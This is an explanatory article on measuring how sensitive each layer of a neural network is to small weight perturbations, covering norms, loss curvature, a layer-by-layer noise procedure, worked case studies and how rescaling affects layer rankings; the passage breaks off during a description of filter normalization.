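# Measuring how sensitive each layer of a neural network is to small changes in its weights

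## Layers, weights and what it means to perturb them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by repeatedly correcting them on example data. The weights are grouped into layers. An input, such as an image or a sentence, passes through the layers in order, and the last layer produces a prediction. To measure how much a trained network depends on the exact weights of one layer, a researcher can change those weights slightly, leave every other layer alone, and record how much the output, or a score computed from it, changes. The size of that change is the layer's sensitivity. A layer is fragile if its sensitivity is high compared with that of the other layers under the same test.

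In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) mention two practical reasons for engineers to care about weight perturbations. Compression stores weights at lower precision and so changes all of them a little, and attackers can flip bits in the memory that holds them.

### A chain of matrices

In the simplest design a layer does two things. It multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, and then it applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. A network with three layers computes

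f(x) = W₃ ρ(W₂ ρ(W₁ x))

where x is the input, W₁ to W₃ are the weight matrices and ρ is the activation function. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and its outputs are scores, one for each possible answer.

Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, trained networks to read handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. The smallest has 784 inputs, one intermediate layer of 20 units and ten outputs, one per digit, so its first weight matrix holds 15,680 weights and its second holds 200. It predicts the digit with the highest output and gets about 94% of unseen images right. Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture, and graph networks mix each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Both kinds of network still multiply by learned weights, so the same test applies.

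### Loss and accuracy

Training needs a measure of error that responds to tiny changes in the weights, called the loss. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and averages the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability over the examples. The loss is a smooth substitute for accuracy, the share of examples for which the correct answer scores highest. Accuracy would be more natural to optimise, but it changes in jumps and, as *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) points out for metrics of this kind, has no usable derivative.

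Loss and accuracy can respond very differently to the same perturbation. If the probability on the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51, nearly five times as much, but accuracy does not change because the correct class is still the most probable. If there are two classes and the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss barely changes (0.67 to 0.71), but the prediction is now wrong. Accuracy depends on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes, and it changes only when some example's margin crosses zero.

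The same thing happens on a larger scale during training. *Boundary Smoothing* reports a model for finding names in text whose loss on held-out data rose after about ten passes through the training data, while its score on the task kept improving. The likely reason is overconfidence, since a few confident wrong answers can raise the average loss. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters made 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its loss on multiple-choice answers eventually rose for both the right and the wrong options, but the gap between them, which determines which option the model chooses, kept widening.

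A perturbation test that measures only accuracy can miss damage to a network. When Maksimov and colleagues added increasingly strong noise inside their digit network, accuracy stayed almost flat over a wide range of noise strengths and then dropped sharply, to 31.6% at the strongest. A researcher who tried only weak noise and measured only accuracy would have called the network robust.

### Skip connections and transformers

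Few modern networks are plain chains. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that stacking more layers could make a plain network worse, even on its own training data. On the ImageNet photo collection their plain network had 27.94% error with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. Their fix was the residual or skip connection, which adds a block's input back onto its output:

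y = F(x) + x

Here F stands for the few layers inside the block, which now only have to compute a correction to x. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer one.

In a block with a skip connection, which outputs x + F(x), noise in the weights of F changes F(x) but leaves x intact. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared the tenth layer of plain and residual networks, 20 and 32 layers deep, and found the residual ones more stable. The comparison covers only one layer position in one family of image networks, so it gives a reason to expect a difference elsewhere but doesn't establish one.

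The transformer, the design behind current language models, consists of blocks with two parts, each with its own skip connection. The attention part moves information between the tokens of a text. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each token's list of numbers into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the mixture back to the original format. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), handles each token separately. One matrix expands the token's list, an activation function acts on the result, and a second matrix shrinks it again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of these models, describes this structure as a running total. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the state at any depth is the original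 token data plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Perturbing one matrix directly alters one term of that sum, and later blocks take the altered total as input, so their terms shift as well.

"Layer" can mean a single weight matrix or an entire block containing at least six, and a ranking of blocks may not agree with a ranking of matrices. Matrices of the same type also don't do the same job at every depth. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 12-layer transformer in which some layers reused the first layer's value vectors instead of computing their own. Compared with a baseline loss of 0.854, reusing them throughout the network raised the loss to 0.872, while reusing them only in the last four layers lowered it to 0.849. Each version was trained from scratch, so the results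 concern what layers need during training, not how sensitive a finished network is.

### How big is a matrix, and how big is a change to it?

To say that a layer's weights changed by 1%, we need a way to measure the size of a matrix. The two usual measures are the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), it is √(9 + 16) = 5. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This matrix stretches (1, 0) by a factor of 3 and (0, 1) by a factor of 4, and it stretches no vector by more than 4, so its spectral norm is 4.

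The Frobenius norm depends only on the sizes of a matrix's entries, while the spectral norm also depends on how they are arranged. A 1% perturbation of this matrix, measured by the Frobenius norm, has norm 0.05. It could have rows (0.05, 0) and (0, 0), or rows of about (0.035, 0) and (0, 0.035). The spectral norm is the most a perturbation can shift the output for an input of length one, which is 0.05 for the first and about 0.035 for the second.

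Layers of the same network can differ considerably in size. Going by the statistics Maksimov and colleagues publish for their digit network, the first weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 32 and the second about 17, but a typical weight is about 0.26 in the first and 1.2 in the second. Adding 0.01 to every weight therefore changes the first layer by almost 4% and the second by less than 1%, which is why many tests scale the perturbation to the layer. *Breaking Visual Conventions* (2026), a paper on image generators, does this for the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer at a time. It adds random noise whose Frobenius norm is a set fraction of each matrix's own, and also randomly rescales the matrix. Because image generators have no accuracy to report, it measures how far the model's prediction moves.

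### Slope and curvature of the loss

Near the trained weights, calculus gives an approximate account of what a small change will do. The gradient g is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss rises if that weight alone increases. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, with an entry for every pair of weights, and it describes how the slopes themselves change, that is, how sharply the loss surface curves. If δ is a small change to the weights of one layer, with all the others fixed, then

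L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

The first added term is linear in the change and the second is quadratic, so doubling the perturbation doubles the first and quadruples the second. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, which leaves only the quadratic term, set by the curvature. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along another, with no interaction between them. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005.

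*Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) uses the formula to choose which weights to remove, following 1989 work by LeCun and colleagues. The paper also gives the main obstacle, which is that a Hessian for n weights has n² entries. For the first matrix of the little digit network, that is about 246 million entries. Less demanding methods use summaries such as the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues.

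*VisionMX* (2026), a study of storing vision models at low precision, applies the same expansion to one group of weights at a time and notes that it can fail when the change is too large or pushes activations across a kink, such as the one in ReLU, where the slope jumps. Training also does not guarantee a zero gradient. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the gradient's size through training. With good optimisers, it fell for a CIFAR-10 image classifier and for the language model BERT, but it hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose on ImageNet, even though the loss kept improving. The linear term can therefore matter in a real test. Its sign flips when the perturbation flips, so it cancels on average over random noise with mean zero, but it may be the larger of the two terms for any single draw, especially for a change chosen to do harm.

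### Weights, activations and inputs

Researchers also add noise in places other than the weights. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, perturb the network's inputs and treat it as a black box. Because their method doesn't perturb individual layers, it gives a single robustness figure for the whole network on a given data set and cannot rank the layers.

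If a layer's weights change from W to W + ΔW, its output before the activation function changes by ΔW times the layer's input. Noise on the weights is therefore equivalent to a particular noise on the signal at that layer, as Labatie (2019) notes in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*. This noise then passes through the later layers, and Tsai and colleagues bound its effect on the network's output. If no weight in a given hidden layer changes by more than ε, the margin between two classes can shift by at most ε times the summed size of the activations entering the layer, times a factor for each later layer that grows with that layer's weights. So a layer can be sensitive because it receives a large signal or because later layers amplify changes in its output.

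A weight change is fixed, but its effect depends on the input, which limits the equivalence in studies that use activation noise as a stand-in. With the perturbation of rows (0.05, 0) and (0, 0) from above, the input (1, 0) produces an output that is off by 0.05, while (0, 1) produces no error. Maksimov and colleagues instead draw fresh noise for every unit and every image, which models a noisy analogue chip well but a permanently altered weight matrix less well. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) derives a closer match, in which noise on the weights acts like a constant shift in the layer's output. But the derivation adds the same random number to all the weights feeding one output, and it assumes that the incoming activations have a similar sum for every input.

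The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. Weight noise enters before the activation function, and Maksimov and colleagues found that noise there did less harm than noise added after it, because their S-shaped activation function flattened part of the disturbance. Experiments that add noise after the function can therefore overstate the effect of a weight change. Results also differ on how activation noise spreads through a network. In Maksimov and colleagues' small networks, noise in the earliest hidden layer hurt accuracy most. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, injected noise at 10% of the size of a layer's input into VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and found that its relative effect shrank quickly through the later layers. The small networks had only 20 units per hidden layer, far fewer than VGG-19,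 and neither result settles what happens when the weights themselves change.

### Two networks with the same score

Suppose two networks of the same design both classify 94% of test images correctly. A researcher adds random noise to the first layer of each, with a Frobenius norm equal to 1% of the norm of that layer's weights, and leaves the other layers unchanged. The first network's accuracy falls to 93.8% and the second's to 81%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone planning to round off the weights to fit a cheaper chip.

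Theory alone does not always identify the most sensitive layer. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026), a paper on graph networks, includes an upper bound on how far a classifier's output can move when its weights change, based on the relative change in each layer. If one layer changes by 1% and the others stay fixed, the bound is the same whichever layer changes. The bound from Tsai and colleagues does vary from layer to layer, but it describes the worst case, which may be far from the effect of typical noise. Finding out which layer of a particular network is fragile requires perturbing the layers one by one and measuring the effect on the output.

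## The basic measurement, one layer at a time

A direct test perturbs one layer of a trained network, evaluates the network, restores the layer and moves on to the next one. It involves no training, so anyone with the weights and some evaluation examples can run it. With random noise as the perturbation, the procedure is:

1. Choose the units to test, which can be single weight matrices, layers or whole blocks.
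2. Evaluate the unmodified network on a fixed set of examples and store the result.
3. For one unit with weight matrix W, draw a random matrix G of the same shape, taking each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Scale it: ΔW = ε ‖W‖ G / ‖G‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.
5. Replace W with W + ΔW, leave every other weight alone, and evaluate the network on the same examples.
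6. Record the difference from the stored result and copy the original W back.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for more random draws, for other values of ε and for every other unit.
8. Combine the differences into one score per unit and sort the units from most to least sensitive.

Dividing the random matrix G by ‖G‖ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ε‖W‖ sets its size. This is a relative perturbation, so with ε = 0.01 its norm is 1% of the norm of W. An absolute perturbation, which has the same norm for every layer, can produce a different ranking of the layers.

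*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the same formula to language models during training, and measures the size of the change after rounding the new weights to the format they are stored in. This matters when ε is small. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so with ε = 0.002 many weights round back to their old values and the actual perturbation differs from the intended one.

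Noise is popular because researchers can increase it gradually, whereas zeroing parts of a network tends to break it outright, as *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) argues. Engineers who want to compress a model often round a layer's weights to a few bits instead, which is called quantization. Rounding is deterministic, so step 7 needs no repeated draws.

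### The unit, and the state of the other layers

How the weights are grouped affects what a sensitivity test can find. Kong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *A KL Lens on Quantization*, rounded the weight matrices of Hymba, a 32-block language model, to 4 bits and recorded the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). One type of matrix raised perplexity by 0.27 on average, and no other type raised it by more than 0.014. A single block also accounted for over 70% of the total rise. Grouping only by type or only by block would have missed one of these patterns.

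Step 5 changes one layer and leaves the others intact. *ScaleBITS* (2026) instead starts from a model with every layer rounded to 3 bits, restores one layer to 16 bits and records how much the loss changes. It does this because a compressed model will run with most of its layers rounded. The two tests can rank the layers differently, because the shape of the loss around the rounded weights can differ from its shape around the original ones.

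### What to record

The simplest measure of a layer's sensitivity is the distance between the original and the perturbed output. *MXSens* (2026) quantizes one layer of a language model at a time and ranks the layers by the Euclidean length of the resulting error in the final output. Output distance can be computed without knowing the correct answers, but it also counts changes that have no effect on the prediction. Kong and colleagues give an example in which a perturbation adds the same constant to every score. The probabilities computed from the scores are unchanged, but the distance grows without limit as the constant grows.

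They recommend the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities directly:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

P is the original model's probability distribution over the possible answers y, and Q is the perturbed model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and swapping them can change its value. For example, if P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.6, 0.4), then KL(P‖Q) is 0.23 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.31.

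Kong and colleagues rounded each layer of six language models to 8 bits, one at a time, and ranked the layers by the rise in perplexity. They used this as the reference ranking to test measures that need less computation. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of layers, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The KL divergence from the perturbed to the original model had an average τ of 0.79, against 0.71 for a distance-based measure.

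Some of their other numbers are hard to reconcile. KL in the opposite direction had a τ of −0.13, even though their mathematical argument for using KL supports that direction. The change in cross-entropy had a τ of −0.06, but perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so the two should rank the layers identically on the same text. The paper may compute cross-entropy against the original model's probabilities instead of the real next token, or the two directions of KL may have been swapped. Before adopting the measure, it would be sensible to check which direction works on the model in question.

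The loss itself avoids these problems when correct answers are available, but the layer ranking it gives depends on the evaluation data. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) rounded each layer of LLaMA-3-8B to 3 bits in turn, measured the damage and restored the layer. They measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text and by loss on school mathematics problems, and the two rankings were unrelated (τ = −0.08). Only two layers were among the eight most sensitive in both rankings, as expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, τ was 0.02.

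Wang and colleagues conclude that different layers matter for reasoning and for predicting ordinary text. They may be right, but sampling noise could produce the same result, since they used 64 samples per measure and report no error bars. Rounding the last layer more than doubled both the perplexity and the mathematics loss, but rounding any other layer changed the mathematics loss by only −1.08% to +2.20%. On a set of science questions, rounding lowered the loss for 24 of the 32 layers. They suggest that rounding can act as a mild regularizer, a constraint that discourages overfitting. But if many of these small changes are noise, the layer rankings for the two tasks would look unrelated even if the same layers mattered for both.

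Accuracy is often too coarse to measure the effect of small perturbations. *Pre-PEFT Probing* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested the image-reading half of two vision-language models in groups of eight layers. It added noise to the outputs of the query, key and value matrices rather than to the weights, but the difficulty is the same. Random noise at a strength of 0.05 lowered one model's score on a broad benchmark by 0.33 points for the middle group of layers and 0.07 for the last group, while repeated runs differed by about 0.3 points. In the other model, the same noise raised the score for all four groups. Only much harsher changes separated the groups. Passing the first model's outputs through a random extra layer lowered the score by 15.8 points for the middle group and 4.5 for the last.

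### Draws and sizes

A layer's score should average over several random draws, because a single draw can give an unusually high or low score. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem when flipping single bits in a network's stored numbers to simulate hardware faults. For each layer and bit position, it fixes a target confidence level and error margin beforehand and chooses the number of flips to meet them. It uses more flips where the outcome is hard to predict, and for faults in weights this cut the number needed by a factor of 11 on average. Someone testing Gaussian noise could similarly start with a few draws for every layer and add more only for layers whose scores are too close to rank.

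Results at several sizes also need to be combined, and a plain average gives the most weight to the largest size. If the effect grows in proportion to ε and the sizes are 0.002, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the last one accounts for 57% of the total. Dividing each result by its ε before averaging gives the sizes equal weight, but it also magnifies any noise in the results at the smallest sizes. Reporting the full curve for each layer avoids having to choose between these averages and shows whether the ranking of layers changes with ε.

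### Signed or absolute changes

A perturbation can lower the loss as well as raise it, so a researcher has to decide whether to average the signed changes or their absolute values. Averaging the signed changes over random draws cancels the gradient term g·δ and leaves only the curvature term ½ δ·Hδ. If the layer has n weights and the change δ has norm r, the signed average approaches

r² × (sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) / 2n

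as the number of draws grows.

The cancellation does no harm at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, but elsewhere it can hide most of the effect. Suppose one draw changes the loss by 0.0010 through the gradient and 0.0001 through the curvature, for a total of +0.0011. The opposite draw then changes it by −0.0010 + 0.0001 = −0.0009. The signed average of the two changes is 0.0001, but the average of their absolute values is 0.0010, ten times larger.

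The curvature term can also cancel, because positive and negative curvature offset each other. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, considered finding where the loss surface is steeply curved by perturbing weights at random and measuring the loss. They rejected the idea because a real network's Hessian has both negative and positive eigenvalues, so the surface curves down in some directions and up in others. A layer with strong curvature of both kinds could have a signed average near zero. They add that the workarounds for getting non-negative measurements also have drawbacks.

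The absolute average doesn't distinguish harm from help. A layer where half the draws improve the network and half damage it gets the same score as one where every draw does damage of the same size. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) still treats a bound on the absolute change as the better statement about stability, because the signed change can be positive or negative. The absolute average is usually the better choice for ranking layers by how much the network depends on their exact weights, and reporting the signed average alongside it shows whether the changes do harm on balance.

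### A graph network with three layers

*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* contains an experiment that follows this procedure almost step by step. The network predicts whether a molecule causes mutations from a graph of its structure, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. It has two graph-convolution layers followed by a linear classifier. The researchers split the molecules into four groups of 1,084 by edge density, trained on one group and tested on another. Twelve ordered pairs of groups and five random seeds give 60 trained networks for each training method.

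For each network they perturbed one layer at a time with ε set to 0.002, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and drew eight random directions at each size. This makes 120 evaluations per network, and 480 for each combination of method, layer and size. They recorded the absolute change in the loss on the test group. For the networks trained with an ordinary weight penalty, the averages were:

| Layer | Mean over the five sizes | At ε = 0.05 | First figure divided by second |
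|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 5.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.78 × 10⁻³ | 0.33 |
| Second convolution | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.35 |
| Classifier | 3.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.33 |

The first layer is the most sensitive, with 3.7 times the sensitivity of the second and almost twice that of the classifier. The layers rank in the same order at the largest size as they do on average.

The last column shows how the change in loss grows with ε. The mean over the five sizes would be 0.35 times the value at 0.05 if the change were proportional to ε, and 0.24 times if it were proportional to ε², as at a minimum. All three layers are close to 0.35, though the first layer and the classifier could have a modest quadratic part. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) derives the same linear behaviour for small proportional changes. If each weight θ changes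 by a fraction e, the loss changes by about the sum of e × θ × (slope of the loss for that weight), so doubling every fraction doubles the change.

Linear growth means that the gradient is not zero. This is because training stopped early, once accuracy on held-out data from the training group stopped improving, and because the researchers measured the loss on a different group, for which training had never minimised it. Their signed averages were small because positive and negative changes cancelled, so they chose the absolute change as their main measure.

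The effects are too small to notice in use. The largest average change in loss, from noise at 5% of the first layer's norm, is about a quarter of one percent of 0.69, the loss from guessing at random between two classes. The network also has only three layers, so the result is weak evidence about which layers would be most fragile in a network with thirty. The 60 networks may include only about 20 independent ones. Training never uses the test group, so networks with the same training group and seed could be nearly identical.

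### What the weight penalties changed

The researchers tested whether training could make the first layer less fragile. A common way to keep weights small is to add a multiple of each layer's squared Frobenius norm to the training loss, with the same multiple for every layer. They compared this uniform penalty with two uneven ones. The front-heavy penalty multiplies the squared norm of layer k, counting from zero, by γ⁻ᵏ, and the back-heavy penalty uses the same factors in reverse order. With γ = 2 and three layers, the front-heavy factors are 1, ½ and ¼ from front to back, and the back-heavy factors are ¼, ½ and 1. For the front-heavy penalty, they chose γ from six values between 1 and 4, using accuracy on held-out data from the training group.

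They tested accuracy in two sets of runs and computed the product of the three layers' Frobenius norms, a rough measure of how strongly the network can amplify a disturbance. The accuracies below are averages over the twelve pairs of groups.

| Penalty | First-layer sensitivity | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set | Change in norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.26% | 61.24% | – |
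| Front-heavy | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.52% | 61.12% | −8.40 |
| Back-heavy | 5.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.47% | 61.16% | −11.02 |

Both uneven penalties reduced the first layer's sensitivity. The penalty that is strongest on the first layer reduced it by 7%, and, oddly, the one that is strongest on the last layer reduced it by more, 12%. Accuracy rose by about a quarter of a point in one set of runs and fell by about a tenth of a point in the other, so it doesn't reveal the change that the perturbation test detects.

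The reductions are less certain than the ranking of the layers. The paper gives no error bars for them, but we can estimate the error roughly. If the change in loss is mostly linear, it follows a bell curve around zero, and its absolute value has a standard deviation of about three quarters of its mean. Eight draws then give one network's score a standard error of about 27%, and 480 draws give the average a standard error of 3 or 4%. The difference between two methods would have an error of about 5% at a single size, somewhat less after averaging over sizes and more after accounting for differences between the trained networks. The 3.7-fold gap between the first and second layers is far larger than this error, but a 7% reduction is not much larger.

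The norm products were a poor guide. They fell in 88% of the paired comparisons for the front-heavy penalty and in 85% for the back-heavy one, as the researchers had predicted. But accuracy tended to drop in the runs where the product fell most, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.65 between the two changes. The product also ranks the layers in the wrong order. If every norm exceeds 1, the product from each layer to the end of the network must shrink from front to back, which would put the classifier last, but the direct test puts it second.

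A further test kept the total strength of the penalty fixed and tried five ways of dividing it among the layers, one of them uniform. The best of the five beat the uniform division in 83% of runs, by 0.42 points on average. The researchers take this as evidence for uneven penalties, but they picked the best option using the test accuracy. If all five were equally good, an uneven one would still score highest about 80% of the time by chance.

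### A scan for a model without an accuracy score

The layer scan in *Breaking Visual Conventions* uses output distance. The researchers wanted to make the image generator FLUX.1 produce more unusual pictures by perturbing its weights, and they needed to know which layers to perturb. FLUX.1 starts from random noise and turns it into an image over 28 steps, and at each step the network predicts how to update the picture. The scan takes one attention layer at a time, and each of the layer's four matrices W receives the change

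ΔW = (γ − 1) W + ρ ‖W‖ G / ‖G‖

The second term is the relative random noise of step 4, with ρ in place of ε. The first rescales the whole matrix by a random factor γ between 0.9 and 1.1. The layer's score is the average of

‖ỹ − y‖ / (ρ ‖y‖)

where y is the original prediction, ỹ is the prediction with the layer perturbed, and the average covers all steps and repeated trials with fresh noise. A length is never negative, so signed cancellation cannot occur. Both predictions start from the same half-finished picture, taken from an undisturbed run, so the score captures the layer's effect at each step without the errors that would build up over a whole generation. The researchers left the text prompt empty to make the result depend less on any particular request, and ran the scan once, with 64 generation runs.

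They set ρ to 1.5, which makes the noise 1.5 times as large as the matrix it disturbs, whereas the graph-network test never went above 5%. At ρ = 1.5, the noise mostly drowns out a layer's learned weights, and the slope and curvature of the loss near the trained weights no longer predict the result. The ranking may therefore differ from one obtained with small noise.

The ranking was useful for its purpose. The researchers perturbed the five highest-ranked layers with a more structured kind of noise and rated the images with a model trained to judge creativity. The images averaged 3.69, compared with 0.95 for five evenly spaced layers, 0.12 for five random ones and 0.03 for the five lowest-ranked. Unperturbed FLUX.1 scored −0.70. Perturbing the top seven layers gave only 2.40, so the rating does not simply rise with the amount of disturbance, and a high creativity score is at best indirect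 evidence that a layer is fragile. The gap between the top five and the bottom five still suggests that the scan found layers with a much larger influence on the final image, even though it tested only single steps with an empty prompt.

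## How the size of the perturbation changes the ranking

The direct test adds noise to each layer, with the size of the noise set to a fixed fraction ε of that layer's own norm. Other ways of giving every layer "the same" amount of noise can change which layer looks most fragile.

### Equal noise, equal norm, equal fraction

A researcher can keep one of three things equal across layers: the noise on each weight, the total norm of the noise, or the noise as a fraction of the layer's norm. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of n weights has a total norm of about σ√n. With σ = 0.01, the norm is about 0.316 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 10 in a layer of a million.

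At a minimum of the loss, adding small random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight in a layer raises the loss by ½σ²T on average, where T is the layer's Hessian trace. The results for the other two rules follow from replacing σ with the noise per weight that each rule implies.

| Equal across layers | Noise per weight | Total norm | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise per weight, σ | σ | σ√n | σ²T / 2 |
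| Total norm, r | r / √n | r | r²T / 2n |
| Fraction of the layer's norm, ε | ε‖W‖ / √n | ε‖W‖ | ε²‖W‖²T / 2n |

If a layer of 1,000 weights and a layer of a million have the same trace, they are equally sensitive to the same amount of noise per weight. When the total norm of the noise is the same for both layers, the small layer is a thousand times more sensitive. When each layer is perturbed by the same fraction of its own norm, the result depends on the size of the weights, because the noise per weight is then proportional to ‖W‖/√n, the size of a typical weight.

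In the digit network of Maksimov and colleagues, adding equal noise to each weight changes the first layer by a larger fraction than the second. Adding noise with a total norm of 0.32 to each layer reverses this, changing the first layer by 1% and the second by 1.9%. Both perturbations are absolute, so calling a test "absolute" does not fully describe it.

### A network with two weights

For example, the network f = w₁w₂x with input x = 1, target 1 and loss ½(f − 1)² has zero loss when w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10.

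Adding 0.01 to w₁ gives f = 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 and a loss of 0.005. Adding 0.01 to w₂ gives f = 0.1 × 10.01 = 1.001 and a loss of 0.0000005. By this test, w₁ is ten thousand times more sensitive than w₂. But raising either weight by 1% gives f = 1.01 and a loss of 0.00005, so they are equally sensitive by the relative test.

The absolute ranking is an artefact of scale. When w₁ and w₂ are both 1, they look equally fragile in the absolute test. If w₁ is changed to 10 and w₂ to 0.1, the network computes the same function, but w₂ looks ten thousand times more fragile than w₁.

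The absolute test can still predict how well a network will perform on a particular device. If an analogue chip adds noise of about 0.01 to every stored number, a network with w₁ = 0.1 will do worse on it than one with both weights at 1. An engineer can fix this without retraining by rescaling the weights before loading them. The absolute ranking therefore applies only to these stored numbers on this hardware, and it does not show which layer the network's function depends on most.

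### Rescaling in real networks

The same trick works in any network with ReLU activations. Because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every positive α, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for one hidden layer. If scaling the activation function's input by c scales its output by cᵖ, then multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and its outgoing weights by c⁻ᵖ leaves the network's output unchanged.

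Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against the idea that networks generalize well when they are in flat regions of the loss. Rescaling by α divides the first layer's gradient by α and its block of the Hessian by α², and multiplies the second layer's by the same factors. They proved that rescaling any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can make its largest curvature arbitrarily large without changing the network's predictions.

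Their argument concerned the sharpness of a whole network, but it undermines an absolute ranking of layers even more. Rescaling by α divides the ratio of the two layers' Hessian traces by α⁴. In the two-weight network that ratio is 100 to 0.01, or 10,000, so α = 10 makes the traces equal and any larger α makes w₂ the more fragile weight.

Batch normalization creates a similar freedom. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance over a batch of examples, so multiplying the layer's weights by ten doesn't change what later layers receive. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how such scaling affects curvature in an image classifier. The largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled the model up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down, with no change in robustness. These measurements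 closely match the factor-of-four change in curvature that scaling the weights by 2 or ½ should produce.

Ordinary training also changes the scale of layers. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) studied a network with two normalized layers, whose scale doesn't matter, and an output layer, whose scale does. The network was trained with four strengths of weight decay, which shrinks weights. The norms of the two normalized layers fell much more than the output layer's. Adding equal noise to every weight would then tend to make the normalized layers look more fragile, partly because of the weight decay setting.

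*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where such a setting reversed a comparison between whole networks. A nine-layer image classifier was trained twice, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192. Without weight decay, the loss surface looked wide around the small-batch solution and sharp around the large-batch one, and adding weight decay reversed this. Both times, the solution with smaller weights looked sharper.

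### Matching the noise to the weights

The simplest reply to Dinh and colleagues is to scale the noise to the norm of each layer's weights. Stutz and colleagues point out that the objection doesn't account for such relative neighbourhoods. They allow each layer a perturbation of norm up to ξ‖W‖, which is the relative perturbation from the direct test with ξ in place of ε. When they halved or doubled their model's weights, the loss curves plotted this way coincided with the original.

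Scaling by layer does not correct for rescaling inside a layer. The ReLU symmetry holds for each unit separately, so one unit's incoming weights can shrink while its outgoing weights grow, with the other units unchanged. In *Normalized Flat Minima*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) give the example of a first layer W₁ with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a second layer W₂ with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Dividing the first row of W₁ by ten and multiplying the first column of W₂ by ten does not change the function, but it raises W₂'s Frobenius norm from 13.2 to 86.6. A "1%" perturbation of W₂ is then more than six times as large as before.

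*Filter normalization*, from Li and colleagues, uses a finer scale. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one unit of an ordinary layer. For filter j of layer i, with weights θᵢⱼ, they draw random noise dᵢⱼ and replace it with

dᵢⱼ ‖θᵢⱼ‖ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖

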